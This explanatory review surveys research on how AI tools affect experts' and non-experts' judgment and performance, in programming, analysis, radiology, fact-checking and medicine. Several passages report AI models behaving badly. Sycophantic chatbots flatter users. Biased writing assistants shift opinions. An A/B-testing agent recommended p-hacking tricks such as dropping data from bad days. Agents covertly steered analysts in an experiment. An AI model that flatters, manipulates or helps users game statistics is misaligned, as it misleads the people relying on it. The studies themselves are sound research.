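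### Experienced and new programmers

A much larger study looked at programming. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) searched for AI-written code in more than 30 million commits (saved batches of changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They trained a neural classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, to recognize AI-written Python functions. This let them estimate how much each programmer used AI without asking them.

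*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the version published in *Science*, covers 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that AI use has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The gains went to experienced developers, who also moved more readily into new areas of programming. Early-career developers showed no significant benefit, according to the Complexity Science Hub, where some of the researchers work.

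The classifier's mistakes may not affect everyone equally. If experienced developers rewrite more of the tool's output, the classifier will miss more of their AI use. Attributing their extra output to too few AI-written functions would then make AI look more useful to them than it is.

The bigger problem is that developers chose when to use AI and what to use it for. Someone who starts an exciting new project may write more code and use AI more often, even if AI isn't the reason for the extra code. Comparing each developer with their own past record would remove the effect of lasting differences such as talent, but not the effect of the new project. Experienced developers may also have more freedom to take on projects where AI helps.

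The number of contributions doesn't measure the quality of the code, either. And a statistically insignificant result for beginners doesn't prove that they gained less than experienced developers, since the estimate for beginners may be imprecise.

Other studies of programmers don't show such a clear advantage for experience. In the three field experiments by Cui and coauthors, less experienced developers gained more. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) describes a study by Chen and Stratton of 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, which estimated the effects of AI coding tools using data on when companies bought licences. The effects were slightly larger for senior engineers, but the difference could be chance. Even 18 months after their company bought the tools, only about half of the engineers had started using them.

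### Whether choosing the task is part of the skill

Imas thinks much of the disagreement comes from how much choice people have. In most experiments that find levelling, researchers give everyone a well-defined task and the tool to do it with. Outside such experiments, people decide whether to use AI, how much time to spend learning it and which problems to use it for. People who already have skill, money or support from their employer tend to use AI more and spend more time learning it, so they benefit more.

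A serious objection to the amplification view is that strong operators may gain more only because they use AI on problems where it helps, not because they are better at using it. The Kenyan owners chose their own questions, and GitHub developers and the people in Anthropic's Claude Code study chose their own projects. When Cruces and colleagues gave everyone the same business problem, AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people.

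Supporters of the amplification view can reply that choosing what to work on is part of judgment, so experiments with assigned tasks leave out one of the main advantages of skilled operators. An employer who wants to know what will happen when a whole office gets an AI tool may learn more from studies in which people choose their own tasks.

Choice of task can't explain all the evidence. Roldán-Monés found amplification even when topics were assigned, although in a small sample. Imas attributes the Kenyan losses to weaker owners taking harder problems to the assistant, but the researchers later dropped that explanation. If their newer explanation is right, the owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed.

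A cleaner test would give strong and weak business owners the same problem and the same two dozen suggestions, then track which suggestions they acted on and how their profits changed. If the weaker owners still made worse choices, better-defined tasks wouldn't be enough, and they would need help choosing among the suggestions.

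## The case that the tool shapes the judgment meant to direct it

Otis and colleagues' newer explanation of the Kenyan results is that owners with better judgment picked better advice. This assumes that each owner's judgment was already in place before they opened the assistant. In research on levelling, the question of how far a tool can make up for weak judgment rests on much the same assumption. A third view is that the tool changes the judgment itself. An analyst who hands a calculation to an AI agent may come away with different opinions about what to calculate, and may have thought less hard about it than she would have alone.

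Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, examines the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter while the agent writes the code and offers advice. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) questions a similar assumption in science. Most systems that generate hypotheses treat scientists' ratings as a fixed standard.

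The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett proposed an earlier version of this view in *Nature*. According to *Doing more but learning less* (2024), they worry that scientists will drift towards questions that suit AI and wrongly believe they are still exploring every testable hypothesis.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before chatbots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a set of gauges during a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. The aid was usually right, and the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time.

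Both groups could read the gauges equally well, so the aid seems to have changed how carefully people looked. In a related study, Mosier and colleagues showed airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. Many of the pilots who shut down the engine later remembered other signs of fire that hadn't been there, so the warning had affected their memory of the evidence as well as their decision.

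In these experiments, the researchers could tell who was wrong because whether a gauge was in the danger zone was a matter of fact. Many professional decisions have more than one reasonable answer, which makes a tool's influence harder to detect.

### Analysts whose agents secretly took sides

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured influence on decisions of this kind. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what. Each analysed data with Claude Code and made a policy recommendation.

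The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized an advice service for farmers. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, explains that the analysts had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%. Because farmers had chosen whether to sign up, and better farmers might have been keener to join, the analysts couldn't simply compare those who joined with those who didn't.

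The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option, and according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, it had to drop the option if the evidence went against it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* gives the results for each decision.

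| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Count each farm equally, or give more weight to those that produce more | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much each group changed over time | 82% |
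| Which farms the result should cover | All members, or only those enrolled in the service | 81% |

On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time, whatever their own preferences, because a coin flip had picked it. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report the result as a difference of 72 percentage points (86% minus 14%) between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative.

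Some analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The 6% is a rough baseline for how often people change their minds for other reasons.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. A fifth coin flip decided which policy the agent would favour, and Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured this, and 36% when it didn't. The main analysis, which allowed for analysts' option to recommend postponing the decision and adjusted for participants' characteristics, found an effect of 17 points, with a *p*-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that a simpler analysis without the adjustments gave 0.037. Both values come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, so the evidence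 for a direct effect is fairly weak.

By that stage, analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, but that estimate depended on earlier choices of method, which the agent had influenced. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from only the agents' assigned preferences on the analytical decisions, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So an agent may change a recommendation most by influencing the calculations behind it.

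### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

OBOZ.UA reports that the agent influenced people who considered the recommendation their own about as much as it influenced those who gave the agent more credit. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

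Repeating an argument doesn't prove dependence, though. The analysts were asked to justify their choices, and someone who finds an argument convincing can use it without thinking to mention its source. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

Another 11 analysts did the task without an agent. Six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who had an agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. Mediafax explains that these 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so they might have made more errors than the others even with an agent.

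The 86% figure doesn't depend on this group, because it comes from comparing agents with opposite preferences. But the comparison can't show what the same analysts would have chosen alone, and it covers only one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also deliberately made the agent's preferences strong enough to measure, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary use.

### People who adopt wrong answers

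Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School study a more extreme form of influence, which they call cognitive surrender. According to Business Report, people who surrender in this way give up control of their thinking and adopt the AI's judgment as their own, even when it is wrong, while remaining highly confident.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave report three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions that tempt people towards a wrong answer. In a question of this type, a notebook and a pen might cost $11 together, with the notebook costing $10 more than the pen. Many people would say the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

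The researchers let some participants consult a chatbot and secretly controlled whether its answers were right or wrong. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its right answers about 93% of the time and its wrong ones about 80% of the time. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though many of its answers were wrong.

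People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its errors, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were less likely to do so. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them after each question whether they were right also helped, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro found an even larger effect in July 2026. According to TecnoAndroid, they gave 3,132 people difficult questions in five experiments and always let them answer "I don't know". When people saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI, they became much less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones barely reduced the effect.

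Feedback may explain why incentives seem to have worked better in Shaw and Nave's study. A reward gives people a reason to be careful but doesn't show them that the tool is unreliable, as feedback can. The questions also differed. Stopping to think often lets someone solve a reasoning puzzle but doesn't help much with a fact they never knew.

### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

A tool can also influence people without giving them an answer to accept. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking, some with an assistant that suggested sentence endings that always favoured one side.

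In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant expressed views closer to the ones it had favoured. Most hadn't noticed that it was biased or that it had influenced them. The survey asked for their own views, so the assistant's influence wasn't limited to the text of their essays.

Some people in the comparison groups read similar suggestions as ordinary text before they wrote, and their views moved less than those of people who wrote with the assistant. Writing with the suggestions therefore seems to have added to the effect, since exposure to new arguments alone should have shifted both groups by about the same amount. Perhaps people grow more committed to a sentence once they have put it in their own essay, though the experiments don't settle this.

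### Chatbots that flatter

The writing assistants pushed people towards views they didn't necessarily hold, whereas a flattering chatbot strengthens a view the operator already has. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

The researchers then ran three experiments with about 2,400 people, who considered a conflict with someone else and got either flattering or less flattering responses from an AI. Those who were flattered became more certain they were in the right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) adds that people preferred the flattering assistant. They are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by switching to a franker one.

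Stored information about a user can make flattery worse. The Scholarly Kitchen describes a 2026 study of two weeks of conversations from 38 people, which tested five models with and without this information. The models often agreed with users more when they had it. Short user profiles had the largest effect on three of the models, but one model showed no significant change.

In professional work, flattery can look like technical help. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some staff wanted good news and asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result. In some sessions, the agent recommended tricks such as removing data from bad days.

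Such a search will usually find an apparent effect if it runs enough tests. At the usual threshold, each test of a useless change has a 5% chance of a false positive, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Tests on overlapping time periods aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. A search like this used to take analysts hours, and an agent can do it in seconds.

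Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* gives some idea of how common such problems are in everyday use. It used an automated tool to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about 1 in 2,100 had severe potential to distort their value judgments. Milder cases made up between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. These figures estimate risk from transcripts and don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. An automated tool could also easily miss a slight preference for one statistical method.

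### When it makes sense to follow the tool

TecnoAndroid objects to the analyst experiment on the grounds that people who change their minds after hearing a good argument haven't necessarily given up their own judgment. Every option in the experiment was reasonable, and the agent argued honestly. An analyst who saw little difference between two methods might sensibly have used the one the agent preferred and saved her effort for something else. Some of those who switched may have held their first opinion only weakly.

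Skilled operators can also use a tool's work without accepting its judgment. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted reports for analysts investigating possible cyberattacks. When analysts deleted its recommendation, they still reused a median of 94% of its draft, compared with 97% when they kept it. Measuring only how much text they copied would have hidden almost all of this disagreement. Repeated arguments may likewise be a poor measure of how far Herdağdelen's participants had deferred.

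In that experiment, a coin flip decided which option the agent supported, so the agent's influence can be separated from the merits of the options. The results show that the agent changed people's choices, but they can't show that it made those choices worse.

This kind of influence can cause problems even if no individual makes a mistake. Suppose two analysts use agents with the same preferences, and each independently follows the agent on 86% of decisions. They will agree on 76% of decisions, and on all four methods about a third of the time, compared with 6% if they each picked at random. A government that commissioned both analyses might take the agreement as confirmation, even though much of it came from the shared tool.

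Experiments with known right answers can show whether a tool's influence does harm, but the result depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's figures, people gained 25 points from right answers and lost 15 from wrong ones, so the chatbot would help on balance if it were right more than 37.5% of the time, assuming people would treat a more or less reliable chatbot the same way. Even so, people followed wrong answers almost as often as right ones, which suggests that they weren't very good at telling them apart.

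Too little deference can also do harm. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes radiologists who frequently overrode an AI tool's confident predictions, although the tool performed better than two thirds of them.

To separate sensible deference from overreliance, researchers need to know what people would do alone and how good the advice is. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a design that provides both. Each clinician treated one randomly chosen case without AI and the others with it. The researchers compared the quality of the clinicians' decisions with the quality in a simulation where they always followed the AI. They also separated cases with good advice from those with poor advice. Clinicians who defer sensibly should move towards the AI more often when its advice is good.

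### Preferences that nobody planted

Herdağdelen and colleagues gave their agents preferences on purpose. Ordinary agents seem to have preferences too, which makes the experiment matter more. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked an agent to analyse a survey in both R and Python. The agent estimated effects for individuals every time it used R, but effects for the population when it used Python. The research question was the same, so Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software libraries in each language.

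Operators can also pass on preferences without meaning to. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents data and a prior belief about a question, but didn't ask for a particular result. The agents' findings still leaned towards the belief. An operator who mentions what she expects to find may therefore get an analysis that supports it, then become more confident because the analysis appears independent.

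### Whether anything protects the operator

All 50 participants in the analyst experiment had relevant experience. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from expertise.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. According to The Transmitter, researchers showed property listings with manipulated prices to estate agents who had an average of seven to nine years' experience. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted the influence, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgment.

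In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the change in their views. The flattering chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also affected people regardless of how familiar they were with AI. The clearest signs of protection come from Shaw and Nave, who found that some people resisted better than others and that feedback with payment helped. But their questions had right answers, so people could learn that the chatbot was unreliable. People choosing between two defensible methods rarely get that kind of feedback.

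Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest having the agent present the best case for both options, or ask for the expert's opinion before giving its own. Asking first may not be enough, because analysts in their study who had already stated an opinion still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

Operators may do better by leaving the agent less to decide. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents drew different conclusions from identical medical data depending on how the task was framed. The researchers then told one model, GLM-5.2, exactly which effect to estimate: the total effect of an exposure on disease, including any effect that works through later changes in the body. They suggest that clear instructions like this can reduce the influence of framing. An operator needs subject knowledge to write such instructions, and has to know which effect she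 wants before the agent starts.

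## The case that the operator makes the result worse than the tool alone

A fourth view is that operators often don't improve on what the tool would have done alone. When a tool is more accurate than its users, they lose accuracy by overruling it when it is right, misreading its output, or leaving out facts it needs. People who hold this view doubt that better training will prevent these errors, and would rather remove the person from the task, or at least from the cases the tool handles well.

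### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. For each one, they compared the combination with whichever had done better alone, the people or the AI.

The combinations beat people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the two.

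| Experiments | Combination minus the better of the two (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The gain on creative tasks could be chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from them, but it still differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work involves a lot of routine filling-in that people can leave to the tool, while in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

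That last step may explain why relative strength matters so much. In over 95% of the systems, the person had the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at telling when to trust it. In one experiment they cite, an AI system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

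A rough calculation separates knowledge of the subject from skill at deciding when to trust the AI. It assumes that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and that people always gave either their own answer or the AI's. Perfect choices between the two answers would then have given 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so there was plenty to gain on both tasks. When only one answer was right, people chose it about 60% of the time on the reviews, less than the 69% they would have got by always siding with the AI. On the birds, they chose it about 86% of the time.

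The comparison is slightly biased against combinations of people and AI. When the two are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment has probably had some luck, and the combination has to beat that score. This can't explain a loss as large as 0.54, where the AI was usually well ahead. A bigger limitation is that researchers chose the tasks and how people worked with the tool. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance.

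Most of these systems were also classifiers that predate ChatGPT. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 420 papers. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 after the researchers removed eight outliers.

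The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear well after the models they test. Still, two reviews covering different studies and different kinds of AI both found that people usually don't get the full benefit of a stronger tool. In the newer review, pairings of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the work, though this is only a correlation.

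### How radiologists misused a good prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) details what people do wrong with a tool's advice on chest X-rays, which averages over many experiments can't show. It opens with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that "We should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years.

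The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether to follow up. They read the X-rays alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI system's probabilities, or with both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

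The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its probability, their estimates moved about 18% closer to it, but their accuracy didn't improve on average and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists could use information the AI didn't have.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's probability helped when it was close enough to zero to clearly rule a condition out. It hurt when it was mid-range, or when the radiologist was already confident that the patient was healthy. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) relates the differences between radiologists to their accuracy and calibration.

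More information shouldn't make anyone worse off if they use it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's reading with their own. Their model uses odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

The AI's evidence is measured by how many times more likely its output would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. Someone who combines the readings correctly gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and their own reading (*d* = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what they have already seen. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading.

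Giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself. A radiologist who moves only a quarter of the way towards the right answer is still better off than one who doesn't move. The harm came because radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. The AI's estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 30%. But compared with the 10% base rate, it looks like fresh evidence of disease. If she counted it in full, she would go up to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she distrusts the AI enough to go up only to about 40%, which is still too high.

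The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although combining the two correctly would have lowered them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and analyse how the overlap between what people and AI know determines whether the advice helps or impairs them.

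### Giving each case to the doctor or the machine

If doctors are bad at combining their own reading of an X-ray with the AI's, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray once the AI has produced its probability: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see that probability. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 and tried a wide range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

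For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's probability. The most accurate division of cases would lead to fewer costly mistakes than radiologists working alone, and would save $4.90 of the $10 in radiologist time. Few cases should go to a radiologist assisted by AI, although hospitals normally use such tools that way.

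This advice follows from the radiologists' mistakes. If they combined the readings correctly, many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI. The participants had instructions, a video and fifty example cases, but we can't tell from the experiment whether months of practice with feedback would correct the mistakes. The AI system was also an academic one from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their advice may not carry over to generative AI.

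Two of the same researchers have since tested dividing work between people and a generative model. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked Americans recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could not. It gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were actually true.

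In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability that each statement was true. They got 73.5% right, about the same as if they had always followed the AI. When the probability was close to 50%, they got 62% right, compared with 50% for the AI alone. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

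The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, and tested them on new participants.

| Who decides | What the person learns from the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, person otherwise | Its exact probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, person otherwise | Nothing about the particular statement | 74.7% |
| AI always | No person involved | 73.3% |
| Person always | One of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
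| Person always | Its exact probability | 72.3% |
| Person always | Nothing about the particular statement | 68.9% |

The best arrangement that included people beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Almost all of that gain came from giving people the right statements to check. Showing them the AI's probability for those statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The AI's advice was much more useful when people had to decide every case.

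The fact-checkers mostly went wrong by trusting their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The radiologists seem instead to have given too little weight to the AI, so telling people how accurate a tool is might help in a hospital but do little for these fact-checkers.

The value of including people also depends on the tool. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

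### Patients who have to describe their own symptoms

Unlike the radiologists and fact-checkers, who got the tool's answer without asking for it, chatbot users can also lose accuracy through what they type. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested this with 1,298 members of the British public. Each person read about a medical situation, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to say what might be causing it and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a comparison group used whatever they normally would.

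The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the written scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the comparison group.

The transcripts suggest that information was lost both when people described their scenario and when they used the chatbot's reply. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out part of what the scenario had told them. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of all conversations, but many people didn't include it in their final answer. So very roughly half of the 60-point gap between the models' score and their users' arose before the chatbot had suggested a relevant condition,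 and half afterwards.

The users were only partly to blame for this. The chatbots often suggested more than one condition, and people with no medical training had to choose among them. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A better chatbot could ask questions when a description is incomplete, as a doctor does.

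### Doctors who have a chatbot to hand

Doctors can also do worse with an AI tool than the tool does alone, even though they should know which symptoms matter and which diagnoses are plausible. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 American doctors worked through written cases, half of them with GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt that the researchers had prepared carefully, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, and most of that advantage was missing from the scores of the doctors who used it.

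A second trial had a different result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about managing a patient, such as whether to order another test or start treatment, instead of finding the diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it and 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone (confidence interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher).

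The doctors in this second trial therefore seem to have used much of what the model offered, though the interval is too wide to show whether they did better or worse than the model alone. Management questions often have several acceptable answers, so a doctor can take a useful consideration from the model and keep her own plan, whereas to benefit from the model on a diagnosis she has to give up her own answer. The trials' results could also differ because the participants and cases were different.

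### What the tool-alone score leaves out

A common reply is that the tool in these comparisons also had human help. Someone with medical training had written each case, chosen which facts to include and left out most of what a patient might have said. The models Bean and colleagues tested did well on this kind of text and much worse when an ordinary person supplied the facts. The 94.9% therefore partly measures the skill of whoever wrote the scenarios.

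*MentalHospital* (2026) describes a test in which AI models interviewed simulated psychiatric patients themselves. Medical trainees outscored the strongest specialized medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures, and experts outscored it by 37. The best models equalled or beat the experts on expressed empathy and the suitability of treatment, but not on the professionalism of their interviews. This kind of work therefore needs a doctor to find out what the problem is.

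The reply has less force in radiology, where the AI read the X-ray without an expert's description and still outperformed most of the radiologists. It is also little help to a patient at home, who has to describe her symptoms whether or not she is good at it. In practice, she can use either a chatbot that depends on her to volunteer the right facts or one that asks for them.

Another reply is that the answer key may favor the model. If graders reward long, complete answers, a language model may score well for listing considerations that a busy doctor had thought of but not written down. In the fact-checking experiment, the official answers came from Wikipedia, which the model may have partly memorized, and a person who found better evidence elsewhere could be marked wrong. The researchers reviewed 50 statements, disagreed with the official answer on three, and couldn't settle another three.

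The answer key for the X-rays was the opinion of other radiologists, so it could contain errors that radiologists share. It probably didn't favour the AI, though. The five specialists had seen the clinical history, which the AI hadn't, and the main results held up when Agarwal and colleagues built the answer key in several other ways. An independent test would have been better, but most chest conditions don't have one, and doctors order the existing ones mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

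Even if the tool is more accurate, a patient harmed by a missed tumour needs somebody to hold responsible, and American regulators have mostly approved medical AI as support for clinicians. Accountability is a reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't improve that person's decisions. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 2.6 points lower when a person had to make every decision than under the best arrangement.

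A hospital could instead put someone in charge of deciding which cases the tool handles and checking the outcomes. To divide the cases well, that person would need to know how much worse it is to miss a disease than to order an unnecessary scan. The radiologists' choices implied that a miss was about twice as bad as a false alarm, but their patients might disagree.

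## Why the same kind of tool narrows gaps in one setting and widens them in another

A chat assistant narrowed the gap between more and less educated adults in Argentina, but a similar one widened the gap between stronger and weaker business owners in Kenya. Both ran on OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family, so much of the difference must come from something other than the quality of the software.

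Benzell and Myers think a tool's effect on the gap depends on how well it does each part of a job compared with each person who does that job. Dang and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Verified, not generated* that the effect depends on who has to check the tool's output. Studies may also disagree partly because researchers measure the gap differently.

### How an improving tool can close a gap and reopen it

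Benzell and Myers treat a job as a set of tasks. Each worker has a level of skill on each task, and so does the tool. Workers do the tasks they are better at than the tool and hand over the rest. The tool therefore raises a worker's output only on tasks where it is better than that worker.

A simplified example, not from their paper, shows what can happen. Two people produce business reports, which involves calculation, writing and design. Worker A has skills of 10, 4 and 4 on these tasks, and worker B has 1, 7 and 7. A report's value is the sum of the three levels, and the tool is equally good at all three tasks.

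| Tool's level | Worker A | Worker B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 | 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 | 4 + 7 + 7 = 18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 | 6 + 7 + 7 = 20 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 10 + 7 + 7 = 24 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | 3 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 0 | 1.00 |

At level 4, the tool makes up for B's poor calculation and does nothing for A. Between levels 4 and 7, A uses it for two tasks and B for only one, so each improvement helps A twice as much. Above level 7, B hands over all three tasks and catches up again. Researchers who tested the level 4 tool would report that AI eliminates the gap. If they then tested the level 7 tool, they would report that AI doesn't change the gap, although both workers now produce far more.

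The paper's own model has two tasks. In its simplest form, it multiplies the skills for the two tasks instead of adding them, and output is the square root of the product. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Weakness on one task therefore reduces the value of strength on the other, much as a brilliant analysis is worth little in an unreadable report. Benzell and Myers also study a more general formula that lets them vary how easily one skill makes up for another.

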